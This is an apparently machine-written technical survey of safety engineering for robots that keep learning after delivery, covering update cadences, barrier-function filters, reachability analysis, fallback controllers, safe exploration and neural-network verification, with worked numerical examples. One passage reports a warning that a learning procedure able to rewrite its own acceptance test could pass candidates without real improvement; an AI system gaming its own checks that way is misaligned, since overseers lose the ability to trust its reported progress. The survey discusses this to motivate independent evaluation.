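# Safety, verification and explanation of robots that learn on their own hardware

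## What on-robot learning is and what it changes

On-robot learning means changing a robot's control policy with data that the physical robot gathers by acting. The policy is the function, often a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The computation may run on board or on a distant server, as long as the data comes from the robot. For most robots with a learned policy, engineers instead train the policy beforehand, in simulation or from human demonstrations, and freeze it before the robot goes to work. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that could let human-shaped robots keep learning after delivery, and describes frozen policies as still the norm.

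Engineers usually decide whether a machine is safe by examining it in the state in which it will run. A robot that learns while operating changes after that examination, so the evidence for its safety has to cover future changes.

### How a learned policy controls a robot

A robot arm might be used to lift mugs out of a crate and set them on a shelf. Cameras and joint sensors measure the scene and the arm's posture. The policy uses these measurements to compute an action, such as moving the hand two centimetres to the left and closing the fingers. A lower-level controller converts the action into motor commands, the arm moves, and the sensors measure the result. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe this as a closed loop because each action changes both the surroundings and what the robot will sense next. Some recent policies are vision-language-action models, large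 neural networks that run in the same loop, taking camera images and a written instruction as input and outputting robot actions.

Control engineers write the loop in two lines. In the notation of Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, slightly simplified:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

u(k) = π(x(k))

Here x(k) is the state at step k (positions and speeds, for instance), u(k) is the command, w(k) is a random disturbance, f is the physics of the robot and its surroundings, and π is the policy. Engineers rarely know f exactly. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until the commands suit the f that the training data reflect. Suppose a technician replaces the arm's worn gripper with a new model that has longer fingers. This changes f but not π, so the arm reaches for a mug exactly as before and its fingertips strike the bottom of the crate.

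A robot's behaviour can change without learning. If the arm misses a mug, sees that it is still in the crate and tries again, a new observation has changed the action, but the policy's weights are the same. SplitAdapter, a humanoid controller that Nguyen and colleagues describe, estimates the mass of the object it is carrying and adjusts its movements with frozen weights. An update, by contrast, is a lasting change to the policy, its memory or its model of the robot's body, and each update makes a new version. The definition includes memory because a stored record can alter later actions even when the weights don't change.

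Controllers that change during operation are older than neural-network policies. Brunke and colleagues contrast adaptive control, which adjusts unknown parameters while the machine runs, with robust control, which finds one fixed controller that copes with every disturbance inside a stated bound. In adaptive control, the designer must know in advance the form of the equation that contains the unknown parameters. A large neural network does not provide such a form, which is largely why the guarantees of adaptive control do not automatically carry over to it.

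### Four cases, from frozen to changing in mid-task

A frozen policy does not change after delivery, so whatever testers learned about the network stays true. Their findings about the arm may become outdated as its joints wear.

In the second case the maker retrains the policy elsewhere and releases it as a new version. For example, the maker receives records of fumbled grasps and some weeks later sends the arm a network that suits the longer fingers. If the retraining used only simulation, this is not on-robot learning. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues for learning that never stops, depicts the resulting performance as a sawtooth. Ability decays until it crosses a threshold set by people, retraining raises it, and the decay starts again. Gao and colleagues note that new weights need validation before release, and that releasing them does not activate them on any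 robot. People can therefore refuse the new weights before release or before activation.

Updating a policy between shifts shortens the cycle. The arm collects data by day and the update runs overnight, so the arm starts each morning with a different network from the one it used the day before. Updates can also be much faster. TTT-Parkour, another system in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, has a humanoid scan unfamiliar terrain, rebuild it in simulation and retrain there, in under ten minutes.

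The fourth case is online learning, in which the robot updates its network while it operates. The arm might adjust its weights after every failed grasp, or many times a minute, so its next movement comes from a network that nobody has examined.

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way of learning continually, but object that people, rather than the learner, decide when it happens. For safety, it probably matters more whether someone has time to check a new version before the robot first moves using it. Continual learning means learning a succession of tasks or conditions while trying to keep earlier abilities. It can take place overnight or in mid-task, so the term does not distinguish between these cases.

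*Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) describes full self-revision, in which a robot revises its memory, goals, predictions, network design and eventually its hardware, and reports that no existing system has achieved it. In most present systems, a person still makes the final choice of which update to adopt, according to *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

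### A fast loop and a slow loop

Nguyen and colleagues separate two clocks. On the fast one, which ticks in milliseconds to seconds, the policy stays fixed and the robot acts: a(t) = π_τ(x(t)), where t counts control steps and τ names the current version. On the slow one, which ticks in hours to months, accumulated experience changes the robot:

s(τ+1) = E(s(τ), e(τ))

The symbol s(τ) stands for everything in the robot that learning can change, which in their account covers the policy, perception, memory, planning and the software's model of the body. The experience gathered since the last update is e(τ), and E is the update procedure. The full equation also has a term for the settings of E, which may themselves change. In their proposed design, s(τ+1) is a candidate that must pass a set of checks before it replaces s(τ).

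The separation helps safety work because it leaves a definite version of the controller to examine while the fast loop runs. Online learning shortens the time available to examine each version. An arm that updates nightly goes through 365 versions in a year. One that updates once a second goes through 28,800 in an eight-hour shift, and no test programme with physical trials could keep up.

In Zhou and colleagues' framework, the update procedure contains its own test for whether to keep a candidate. They warn that if the procedure can also rewrite this test, candidates may pass without making the robot any better. They therefore require a separate evaluator, with tasks and scores that the learner can neither read nor modify.

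### Why let a robot change after delivery

One reason for a robot to learn on its own hardware is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how it behaves in simulation and on hardware, which exists from its first day of work. Behdin and colleagues attribute the gap to friction, mass and inertia that are hard to model precisely, rendered images that differ from camera images, and different delays between sensing and movement. Engineers can narrow the gap in advance by training across many simulated frictions, masses and lighting conditions so that the real robot falls within the range, but this only helps until the robot drifts outside it.

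Robots do drift. Behdin and colleagues point out that even an industrial arm that repeats one motion in one place loses accuracy as its joints wear. Crates, mugs, lighting and the instructions of the people in charge also change. The robot's own actions affect what it meets later. For example, an arm that always takes the easiest mug first is left with the awkward ones. Changes in the robot's body are especially hard to notice because, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, the body also produces the measurements. A technician who fits a new gripper can tell the software, but a joint loosens slowly without anyone reporting it.

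None of this proves that the arm must learn. Recalibration might fix the gripper problem in minutes, and Gao and colleagues treat it as an open question which differences between bodies calibration can correct and which require new behaviour. There is also a direct safety argument for freezing the policy, since testers can examine a fixed policy at length, catalogue its failures and establish its limits before anyone relies on it. Behdin and colleagues reply that conditions will change, and that a fixed policy will then either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which has risks of its own. In their test environment, a pendulum's joint gradually rusts, and the fixed policy fails while the continual learner keeps working.

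The reply shows that freezing has drawbacks, but not that learning has smaller ones. The two successful deployments in the paper are a code-completion tool and a system that matches drivers to riders, where one bad decision breaks nothing. The argument also depends on a trustworthy signal of how well the machine is doing. The paper concedes that a degrading sensor can corrupt that signal, and sensor wear is one of the faults that learning is supposed to compensate for.

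### What learning changes for safety

Many on-robot methods use reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. It has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not know. To find out whether the longer fingers hold a mug better near its base, the arm must grip one there. Brunke and colleagues therefore ask for safety during learning as well as in the finished policy, and they define three levels of it. Let c measure how far the robot is over some limit, so that c ≤ 0 means it is within the limit. A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every step. A probabilistic constraint requires it with at least a stated probability p. A soft constraint only penalizes violations, so an arm that learns grip force under a penalty alone may crack many mugs while learning.

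A robot that is within its safety limits may already be unable to avoid breaking them, as when an arm is swinging towards a bystander too fast to stop in time. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which some available control can keep the robot within its limits indefinitely. Designers may place a safety filter outside the learned policy to check each proposed action and replace any that would break a limit. They may also add a simpler, trusted fallback controller that takes over when the learned policy must not act.

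Physical trials are also slow and expensive. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting position to success, failure or time-out. After each episode, a person or a machine has to put the mugs back in the crate. Zhou and colleagues stress that a robot records only partial and noisy traces of what happened, which makes failures hard to diagnose and improvements hard to confirm without many repetitions. Some outcomes, including injury to people who share the workspace, are irreversible.

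Engineers can undo a bad release on a robot by returning to the previous version, as they do with other software. This is called rollback, and it restores only the software. Gao and colleagues caution that it may not bring back the earlier behaviour after a physical change. The arm's last version with a long clean record learned on the old gripper, so reinstating it sends the fingertips into the bottom of the crate again.

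Test results become outdated for a related reason. According to Gao and colleagues, a safety claim applies only to a specific policy on a specific body under specific conditions, and an update can invalidate it even if task performance improves. The update may also disrupt the safeguards, for instance if a monitor is still calibrated to the previous version's behaviour.

Catastrophic forgetting, the most severe form of the problem, is the loss of an earlier ability caused by learning something new. It happens because many behaviours share one set of weights, so changing the weights to improve one behaviour can damage another. Nguyen and colleagues measure it as the average, over all earlier skills, of the best past score minus the present score. This average can stay low even when the robot has lost one rare reaction, such as letting go when a hand is caught. They point out that an update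 can raise overall performance and still remove a seldom-used behaviour that safety depends on, and they know of no humanoid system that explicitly prevents this. *SafeAdapt* (2026) found that, in simulated grid-world navigation tasks, policies lost safety constraints they had previously respected, even with standard methods meant to limit forgetting. Some forgetting is desirable, though. The arm should discard what it knew about the old gripper's reach while keeping what it knew about hands.

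### Trusting an action, a version or an update

People who ask whether such a robot is trustworthy may be asking about a single action, a version of the policy, or the update procedure. For an action, they might ask whether this grasp will stay within the force limit, which a safety filter can sometimes determine without an evaluation of the whole policy. For a version, they might ask whether tonight's network behaves acceptably across the crates and mugs it will meet. For the update procedure, they are asking about networks it has yet to produce. A good record for Monday's version is little evidence about Tuesday's unless we know something about how the update changed it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that for self-changing robots the unit of approval is the update.

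They sketch what approval could involve, using the example of a humanoid whose gripper has been replaced. The robot's predictions about grasping are uncertain at first, so the checks should allow only a small correction, test again after a few episodes, and allow larger changes as the uncertainty falls. The weak point is the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty, because if that estimate is too low, the checks will allow larger changes too early.

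The ways of gaining trust also differ. Formal verification proves by computation that a policy meets a stated property for every input in a stated range, for instance that the commanded speed stays below a limit wherever the mug lies in the crate. Testing involves running the robot and counting outcomes such as grasps and drops. It can reveal faults that nobody thought to state as a property, but it covers only the conditions that the testers tried or sampled. Robotics papers often use "verification" loosely for any check before release. The "verification gate" of Nguyen and colleagues, for example, is closer to testing, because it is a trial in a simulator or in a learned model that predicts the results of actions.

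An explanation is an account for people of why the robot acted as it did or why its behaviour changed. If an operator is told that the arm now approaches more slowly because its fingers are longer, they can judge whether the change makes sense. The explanation is useful for this only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the action. An explanation can be fluent without being faithful, and the policy may be dangerous even when the explanation is faithful.

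Evidence on these matters comes from several sources. Mathematicians and control engineers prove bounds on what a robot can do while it is learning, under assumptions about its physics. Software can check a network before and after an update. Laboratory experiments record how robots performed when they learned on their own hardware, and statistical methods determine how far the number of successes can be generalised beyond the trials. Researchers also study whether explanations are faithful and whether they help people decide. Accident reports and field records show what happened outside the laboratory, if someone logged which version was running. Standards and law determine what a manufacturer has to demonstrate. EU machinery law uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for behaviour that changes through machine learning, but the term's exact scope is disputed.

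## Proofs of safety while a robot is learning

A proof about a particular network must be repeated whenever the network changes (the next section covers such proofs). Control engineers can avoid this by proving properties of the components around the policy instead. For example, they can prove that a safety filter keeps the robot within its limits whatever action the policy proposes. This proof does not depend on the policy's weights, so it holds throughout training.

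Earlier researchers protected learning robots with precautions designed for particular experiments. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) describe a helicopter whose pilot could take over by remote control, a car that practised power slides on an empty test track, and a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that flew inside a safety net. Such precautions do not carry over well to other settings, and handing control to a pilot in an emergency is a known cause of accidents. Fisac and colleagues proposed a filter that would work with any learning algorithm and interfere only when safety required it.

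### A speed limit that holds for any policy

Suppose a mobile robot drives towards a person who is standing still, and it must not come closer than 0.5 m. Let d be the distance between them and v the speed of approach. The filter enforces

v ≤ α(d − 0.5 m)

where α sets how quickly the permitted speed falls as the gap closes. With α = 1 per second and d = 1.5 m, the limit is 1.0 m/s. If the policy requests 1.4 m/s, the filter sends 1.0 m/s to the motors. A request for 0.7 m/s passes unchanged.

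Let h = d − 0.5 m be the robot's remaining margin. The margin shrinks at speed v, so the rule is equivalent to dh/dt ≥ −αh. A margin that loses at most a fixed proportion of itself per second never reaches zero, since h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so the robot never crosses the line. With α = 1 per second, a robot that starts with 1 m of margin and always drives at the limit has 0.37 m left after one second and 0.05 m after three. The proof does not depend on the policy, so the robot would still stay out even if an overnight update made the policy always request full speed.

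Control engineers call h a control barrier function. It is positive inside the limits and zero at their edge, and in every permitted state at least one available command satisfies the inequality. At each step, the filter chooses whichever of these commands is closest to the policy's output. *Safe and Interaction-Aware Local Motion Planning in Human-Centered Environments* (Knödler, 2025) combines such filters with policies learned by imitating people, because these policies can be socially acceptable but have no formal guarantee of safety.

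Suppose now that the robot's true speed, so far equal to the commanded speed u, can exceed it by up to 10% plus 0.1 m/s. The filter has to keep the worst case within the limit, so 1.1u + 0.1 ≤ 1.0, and the highest permitted command at 1.5 m falls to 0.82 m/s. If data from the robot reduce the possible error to 2% plus 0.02 m/s, the condition becomes 1.02u + 0.02 ≤ 1.0 and the permitted command rises to 0.96 m/s. The person is equally well protected in both cases, as long as the stated error is correct. The smaller error also lets the robot work closer to the person, because the permitted command reaches zero at 0.52 m instead of 0.6 m.

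The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. At 1.0 m/s and a distance of 1.5 m, the robot must begin braking at 1.0 m/s² to obey the rule. If it can brake at only a = 0.4 m/s², it needs v²/(2a) = 1.25 m to stop and comes to rest 0.25 m from the person. With this braking limit, a function of distance alone is not a valid barrier function, because the robot can reach states in which no available command satisfies the inequality.

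Knödler identifies limited commands and errors in the model as the two remaining difficulties in building barrier functions for complex machines. The method in the thesis starts from any existing policy, evaluates how that policy would perform under the worst disturbances within a stated bound, and builds the barrier function from the result. For the robot with weak brakes, the existing policy could be to brake as hard as possible, and evaluating it would give the stopping distance. Knödler tested a practical approximation of the method in simulation and on a quadrotor, treating model errors as disturbances.

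### Safe sets and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The stopping distance also defines the safe set of the robot with weak brakes. The robot can stay out of the forbidden zone if v²/(2a) ≤ d − 0.5 m, which allows speeds up to 0.89 m/s when d is 1.5 m. For more complicated machines, nobody can write the safe set down by hand, but Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute it numerically.

Fisac and colleagues set up the computation as a game in which one player chooses the robot's commands and the other chooses the disturbance, within a stated range. A function l(x) measures how far state x is inside the limits, for example d − 0.5 m. The score is the lowest value of l at any future time. The first player tries to maximize the score and the second to minimize it, and V(x) is the score when both play perfectly from state x. The safe set is the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0, because from those states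 the right commands will keep the robot within its limits against every disturbance in the range.

Without disturbances, V for the braking robot is d − 0.5 m − v²/(2a) while the robot approaches the person. If a slippery floor could reduce its braking to 0.3 m/s², the opposing player would always choose it, and the highest safe speed 1.5 m from the person would fall from 0.89 to 0.77 m/s.

The computation also yields the safest command in every state, π*(x). With these two results, and π again standing for the learned policy, the filter is

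u = π(x) if V(x) > 0

u = π*(x) otherwise

Inside the safe set, the learning algorithm is unrestricted and can even change π. The robot moves continuously, so it can leave the set only through its edge, and overriding the policy there is enough to keep it inside. The filter in the speed example changed the request as little as possible. Fisac and colleagues considered doing the same, but chose the safest command because it regains the most margin, which helps if the model is slightly wrong.

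The method needs far more computation for machines with many moving parts, because the solver usually works on a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a quadrotor that only moves up and down has 10,000 combinations of height and speed. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables and 10^28 combinations. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge the poor scaling and limit themselves to small problems, though they cite ways of splitting some larger problems into parts. The model behind a proof is therefore often much simpler than the machine, as in their flight experiment, where the model was a point mass.

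### Predictive filters, fallback controllers and switches

A predictive safety filter checks each requested action by planning ahead from the robot's present state, which avoids computing the whole safe set. A solver searches for a sequence of commands that begins with the requested action, stays within the limits and ends in a known safe state, such as standing still. If there is no such sequence, the filter substitutes the nearest action that has one.

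Consider again the robot with weak brakes, 1.5 m from the person and moving at 0.85 m/s. The policy outputs a command to hold this speed for another 0.1 s. The robot would travel 8.5 cm and then need 90 cm to stop. The total of 98.5 cm is within the 1 m available, so the filter allows the command. After 0.1 s the policy outputs the same command, but only 91.5 cm remain, so the filter applies the brakes.

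The planning method behind this is model predictive control. Brunke and colleagues describe a controller that optimizes a sequence of commands over a fixed horizon, applies only the first, then optimizes again at the next step. One way to allow for model error is to plan with limits tighter than the real ones while a second controller keeps the robot within a known distance of the plan. If that distance is 5 cm, a plan that stays 0.55 m from the person keeps the robot at least 0.5 m away. The solver must finish within each control step, which can be hard on a fast robot.

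The Simplex arrangement replaces the planner with a ready-made fallback controller. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) summarizes it as a switch from an unverified advanced controller to a certified backup when a monitor predicts a loss of safety. On the mug-lifting arm, the learned policy would place the mugs, the fallback controller would stop the arm, and the switch would compare the arm's stopping distance with the free space around it. Engineers have to verify only the fallback controller and the switch, so they can change the learned policy as often as they like.

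The switch must act while the fallback controller can still succeed. A fallback that needs 0.3 seconds to halt the arm can't prevent a collision if it takes over 0.1 seconds before contact. The learned policy can therefore have control only in states from which the fallback keeps the arm within its limits. People can verify a simple fallback, but it usually succeeds from fewer states than the best possible controller would, so the arm loses some performance.

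Some designers also let the robot learn when to switch policies. In Recovery RL, a method reviewed by Malaniya and colleagues, a network trained on examples of past violations estimates the probability of another. A recovery policy takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold. This avoids building a model or a formal monitor, but the robot's safety then depends on a learned estimate, which is most likely to be wrong in situations that the examples did not include.

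### A guarantee of reaching the goal

Malaniya and colleagues' wrapper also combines a learned policy with a fallback controller, but their theorem is about reaching a goal. They assume that the fallback controller brings the system to a specified set of goal states with probability at least 1 − ε from any starting state, and prove that the combination does too. On the arm, the goal might be the hand at rest above the shelf.

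The wrapper uses a critic, a network trained alongside the policy to estimate how much reward will follow from a given state. The wrapper keeps a record of the critic's value. If the current value exceeds the record by at least a fixed amount ν, the wrapper raises the record and lets the learned policy act. Otherwise, it lets the policy act with a probability that shrinks over time. In all other cases, and by default whenever the system is in the goal set, the fallback controller acts.

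The proof works because the learned policy eventually stops being chosen in either of the two ways. Engineers cap the critic's output, so the record can rise only a limited number of times. If it starts at −100, the cap is 0 and ν is 5, it can rise at most 20 times. The probabilities of the random choices add up to a finite total, so these choices almost surely stop too. After that, the fallback controller acts alone and reaches the goal as reliably as it would have from the start. The proof doesn't depend on how good the learned policy is, so although the policy and critic stay fixed within a run, a maker could install a new policy and a new capped critic between runs without affecting the theorem.

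The guarantee does not cover harm done before the robot reaches its goal. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper neither detects nor prevents constraint violations. An arm could strike someone before its hand came to rest above the shelf and still satisfy the theorem. The basic theorem also sets no deadline for reaching the goal. If the probability of a random choice starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.1% per step, the learned policy still has at least a 37% chance of acting after 1,000 steps, by which time many tasks are over.

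Under further assumptions about the critic and the speed of the fallback controller, they prove bounds for finite times. For example, the probability that the system strays further than R from the goal within T steps is at most (T + 1)Δ/R, where Δ bounds its average distance from the goal. With Δ = 1 m, R = 10 m and T = 99, this bound is 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. In four simulated tasks, including an underwater vehicle and a treasure-collecting robot, they found that the wrapper could perform well while reaching the goal at the highest possible observed rate. They did not test it on hardware.

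### Learning the error bound

The speed filter became less restrictive when its assumed error fell from 10% plus 0.1 m/s to 2% plus 0.02 m/s. Engineers need to justify the smaller error, and many use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a curve to measurements and surrounds it with a band of uncertainty. The band is narrow near the measurements and wide in conditions the robot has not yet experienced.

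Fisac and colleagues subtract the motion their simple model predicts from the motion they measure, and fit a Gaussian process to the differences. This gives a plausible range of errors for every state on the grid. They use that range as the disturbance in the game and recompute V. As data accumulate, the range usually narrows, the safe set grows, and the learning algorithm has more room to explore.

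Proofs need a version of the band that holds throughout learning. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the inequality

|μ_n(z) − f(z)| ≤ β_n σ_n(z)

where z is a state together with an action, f(z) is the true next state apart from random noise, μ_n(z) is the prediction after n episodes and σ_n(z) is its standard deviation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every state, action and episode at once. This is much stronger than a band with a 95% chance of being right in each separate episode, which would be wrong in about five episodes out of every hundred. The price is a wider band. Its width depends on

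β_n = B + √(2(γ_n + 1 + ln(m/δ)))

where m is the number of state variables, γ_n measures how much the data gathered so far could have revealed, and B limits how far the true physics may depart from the engineers' initial model.

Engineers have to supply B in advance, and if they choose it too small, the inequality is no longer guaranteed to hold with probability 1 − δ. Another weakness is that, for fixed assumptions about the curve's smoothness, σ_n depends on where the robot took its measurements, not on what it measured. A surprising result therefore shifts the prediction without widening the band. Fisac and colleagues re-estimate the smoothness settings with every batch of data, so surprises can widen their band, but the inequality above assumes that these settings are known from the start.

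Their other protection is to check continuously whether the bound still fits. They proved that the bound only has to be correct along one contour of V, a surface where V has a constant, non-negative value. If the safe controller takes over whenever the robot reaches that contour, the robot stays inside it. So if the model is wrong near the edge of the safe set but right further in, the controller can still protect the robot by intervening earlier. A monitor compares new measurements with the predicted range and triggers early intervention when confidence falls below a chosen minimum.

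Fisac and colleagues tested this on a small quadrotor, which started from uninformative policies and learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground without crashing. When a fan then created a disturbance that the model did not include, the monitor detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the uncertain region. Without the monitor, the same disturbance could drive it into the ground even under a robust safety policy. A survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), describes this as a comparison of flight with and without online learning, but Fisac and colleagues attribute the difference specifically to the check on the error bound. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work on a real machine, but a test of one aircraft moving along one axis cannot confirm the probability in the proof.

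### Exploring from a known safe start

A filter lets a robot explore inside a region that engineers have already found to be safe. Methods for safe exploration also let the robot enlarge that region as it learns. Suppose the mug-lifting arm wants to set mugs down faster, but the impact must stay below 20 newtons. Engineers know that 0.1 m/s is safe, and the arm measures an impact of 8 newtons at that speed. They assume the force rises by at most 100 newtons for each extra metre per second. If so, the force cannot exceed 20 newtons at any speed up to 0.22 m/s. The arm tries 0.20 m/s and measures 14 newtons, which extends the safe range to 0.26 m/s. A trial at 0.26 m/s produces 17 newtons and extends it to 0.29 m/s.

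SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, works on this principle and uses a Gaussian process to allow for noisy measurements. The method depends on the assumed rate of increase. If the force could in fact rise by 200 newtons for each metre per second, the trial at 0.20 m/s might have produced 28 newtons and cracked the mug.

Vignola and colleagues apply the idea to whole policies. Their algorithm first draws M random versions of the robot's physics, all consistent with the initial model and the bound B. Before each episode, it trims these versions to stay inside the latest uncertainty band. Among the policies that are safe under all M versions, it then searches for the one with the highest predicted reward. The chosen policy must also visit enough states where the predictions are still uncertain. Exploration ends when no safe policy would do so.

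They measure safety by an expected cost, meaning the average over many possible runs of the total cost in an episode, and require it to stay within a budget b. The safety theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Random noise in the robot's motion follows a Gaussian distribution and is independent from one step to the next.
- The true physics differs from the initial model by no more than the known bound B, for a known type of smoothness.
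- At least one policy stays within the budget, with some margin to spare, under every version of the physics that the initial model allows.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that the algorithm runs has an expected cost of at most b. For δ = 0.05, this probability is at least 90% for all episodes together. Under two more assumptions, on how smoothly the model varies and how fast information accumulates, exploration provably ends after finitely many episodes with a nearly optimal policy.

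The policy that the algorithm finds is optimal only among those it can reach by small safe changes. For example, a car may have learned to pass an obstacle on the left. Passing on the right may be faster, but if every gradual change from one route to the other includes a policy that drives straight into the obstacle, the algorithm will never find the better route.

The proof requires M to be large enough that at least one random version lies within a small distance ζ of the true physics. The algorithm also holds back part of the budget to cover the remaining difference, and this reserve grows with the square of the episode's length. The required M can be very large. For example, with two state variables, B = 2, δ = 0.05, and a 5% chance that a random draw for one variable stays within ζ of the initial model, the formula gives about 65,000 versions. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their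 simulations with Gaussian processes, and for the main results they drew them by a faster method that the theory does not cover. The algorithm still stayed within its budget on two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A variant that checked safety only under the average prediction exceeded the budget on both.

The researchers tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. Its controller ran 60 times a second and used recent measurements to compensate for delays, which brought its inputs to 45. Gaussian processes handle that many inputs poorly, so the researchers used five neural networks instead and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They first collected 25,000 steps of real driving, about seven minutes, with a policy that was safe but earned reward slowly. The car then learned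 over 75 episodes, and they repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They measured safety by the kinetic energy lost in collisions and set a limit of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. They report that the car improved on its initial policy and remained safe by this measure, while a version that relied on the average estimate lost more energy in collisions.

The experiment is encouraging evidence for the algorithm's design, but it did not test the theorem. Vignola and colleagues say that the version with neural networks does not inherit the guarantees. The theorem also guarantees less than "safe learning" may suggest, because it limits only expected cost. A policy that causes no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 1,000 in the other has an expected cost of 10, within the budget of 15. Brunke and colleagues put limits on expected cost, along with penalties, in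 the weakest of their three levels of safety. A limit on the average may be good enough for scuffed tyres, but where people could be injured, engineers would normally want a limit that applies at every moment. Vignola and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

### Where the premises can fail

All these proofs need a correct bound on the difference between the model and the robot. The theorems of Vignola and colleagues assume that the robot's physics is unknown but fixed, yet wear and other changes are among the main reasons for learning on hardware. After a joint loosens, measurements from before the change still narrow the uncertainty band, even though they no longer describe the robot accurately. Discarding them would widen the band, and the robot would have to slow down until it had gathered new data.

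In the speed example, an outdated bound can let the robot exceed its speed limit. Suppose the robot collected its data on a dry floor and the filter now permits 0.96 m/s at 1.5 m. On a wet floor the error returns to 10% plus 0.1 m/s, and the true speed can reach 1.16 m/s where the limit is 1.0 m/s. The filter continues to reduce the command as the robot gets closer, so the robot would cross the line at up to 0.1 m/s. A machine with more momentum or weaker brakes would cross it faster.

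A wide fixed margin would have avoided the error but made the work permanently slower. Updating the margin from data recovers the speed, but the filter is then learning too. An update to the error bound can remove protection even if the policy stays the same, so it needs at least as much scrutiny as a policy update.

A monitor such as the one on the quadrotor helps if conditions change gradually. Fisac and colleagues derive a minimum time for which a currently correct bound will stay correct. It equals the gap between the present error and the edge of the bound, divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can close. If the gap is 0.06 m/s and closes by at most 0.3 m/s for each second of driving, the bound will stay correct for at least 0.2 seconds. This calculation assumes that the error varies smoothly from place to place. A patch of oil on the floor breaks that assumption, and the robot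 may already be sliding when it detects the change.

The proofs also largely assume accurate sensing. Brunke and colleagues assume direct, possibly noisy, measurements of the robot's state and do not address how to estimate it. Fisac and colleagues assume that the state is fully observable, and the race car got its position from a motion-capture system, which a robot in a warehouse or a home will rarely have. If the sensors measure 1.5 m when the person is 1.3 m away, the speed filter permits 1.0 m/s where the correct limit is 0.8 m/s. Engineers can subtract 0.2 m from every reading to cover errors of that size, but the robot will then be slower than necessary whenever the reading is accurate. This margin also doesn't help when the sensors miss a person altogether.

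Every proof of safe exploration also needs a starting point that people already know is safe because, as Vignola and colleagues point out, nobody can certify any policy as safe without prior knowledge. For the race car, this was a policy safe enough to collect the first data. After a modification, such as fitting longer fingers to the mug-lifting arm, the old starting point may no longer be safe. Engineers would have to establish a new one, perhaps with the hand higher above the crate, and let the arm expand its range again from there.

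People make it especially hard to choose a bound because, as Knödler notes, their behaviour is difficult to predict and the robot's own actions influence it. Suppose the person in the speed example may walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The gap then closes at v + 1.6 m/s, and the robot must already be standing still when the person is 2.1 m away. If the person comes any closer, the robot has to retreat. A robot bolted to the floor cannot retreat, so its safe set is empty under the rule "never within 0.5 m of a person". Its designers would need a different rule, for example that the robot must have stopped by the time a person comes that close.

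Better predictions of pedestrian movement could justify a smaller allowance for walking, but they do not establish how fast the next person might walk, which a worst-case proof requires. Knödler also developed a method that refines a prediction model with the robot's own observations while preserving what the model learned before. It outperformed simple retraining on the newest data.

Finally, a safety filter can enforce only the limits that someone has expressed as a formula. Limits on distance and speed are easy to write down, but they don't stop the robot from dropping a mug of hot tea at a person's feet. Engineers can add a constraint for each hazard they recognise, but each one leaves the robot fewer permitted actions, and the constraints can conflict. If two people approach the robot from opposite ends of a corridor, backing away from one brings it closer to the other, and no command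 satisfies both distance limits.

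## Checking learned controllers by computer before and after an update

Formal verification examines the policy itself, unlike a safety filter. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated range. After an update, engineers need either a new proof or a reason the old one still holds.

### Proving a speed limit for a very small network

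Suppose the mug-lifting arm is moving its hand towards the shelf. Let x be the remaining distance in metres, between 0 and 1, and let v be the speed in metres per second that the policy commands. A very small network might compute

v = ReLU(x − 0.2) + 0.5·ReLU(0.6 − x)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Larger networks combine thousands of such units in layers. The engineers want to prove that v ≤ 1 for every x in [0, 1].

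Trying individual distances cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many of them. Bound propagation sends the whole range through the network at once. The value of x − 0.2 lies between −0.2 and 0.8, so the first ReLU gives at most 0.8. The second gives at most 0.6, which the weight of 0.5 reduces to 0.3. The sum is therefore at most 1.1. This bound is correct, but it is above the limit, so it does not prove that the speed stays within the limit. No distance produces 1.1 m/s, because the first term is largest at x = 1 and the second at x = 0.

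The verifier can get a better bound by splitting the range at x = 0.6. Between 0 and 0.6, the terms are at most 0.4 and 0.3, so v ≤ 0.7. Between 0.6 and 1, the second term is zero and v ≤ 0.8. The speed therefore never exceeds 0.8 m/s, so the limit holds. Branch and bound is the general form of this method. The verifier computes bounds, splits every piece where they are inconclusive, and computes bounds again for the new pieces. In larger networks it often splits on whether a particular ReLU is active, rather than on the inputs.

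Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Over the whole range, the first term is at most 0.8x and the second is at most 0.3(1 − x). Adding these linear bounds gives v ≤ 0.3 + 0.5x, which is at most 0.8, so this method proves the limit without a split. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound.

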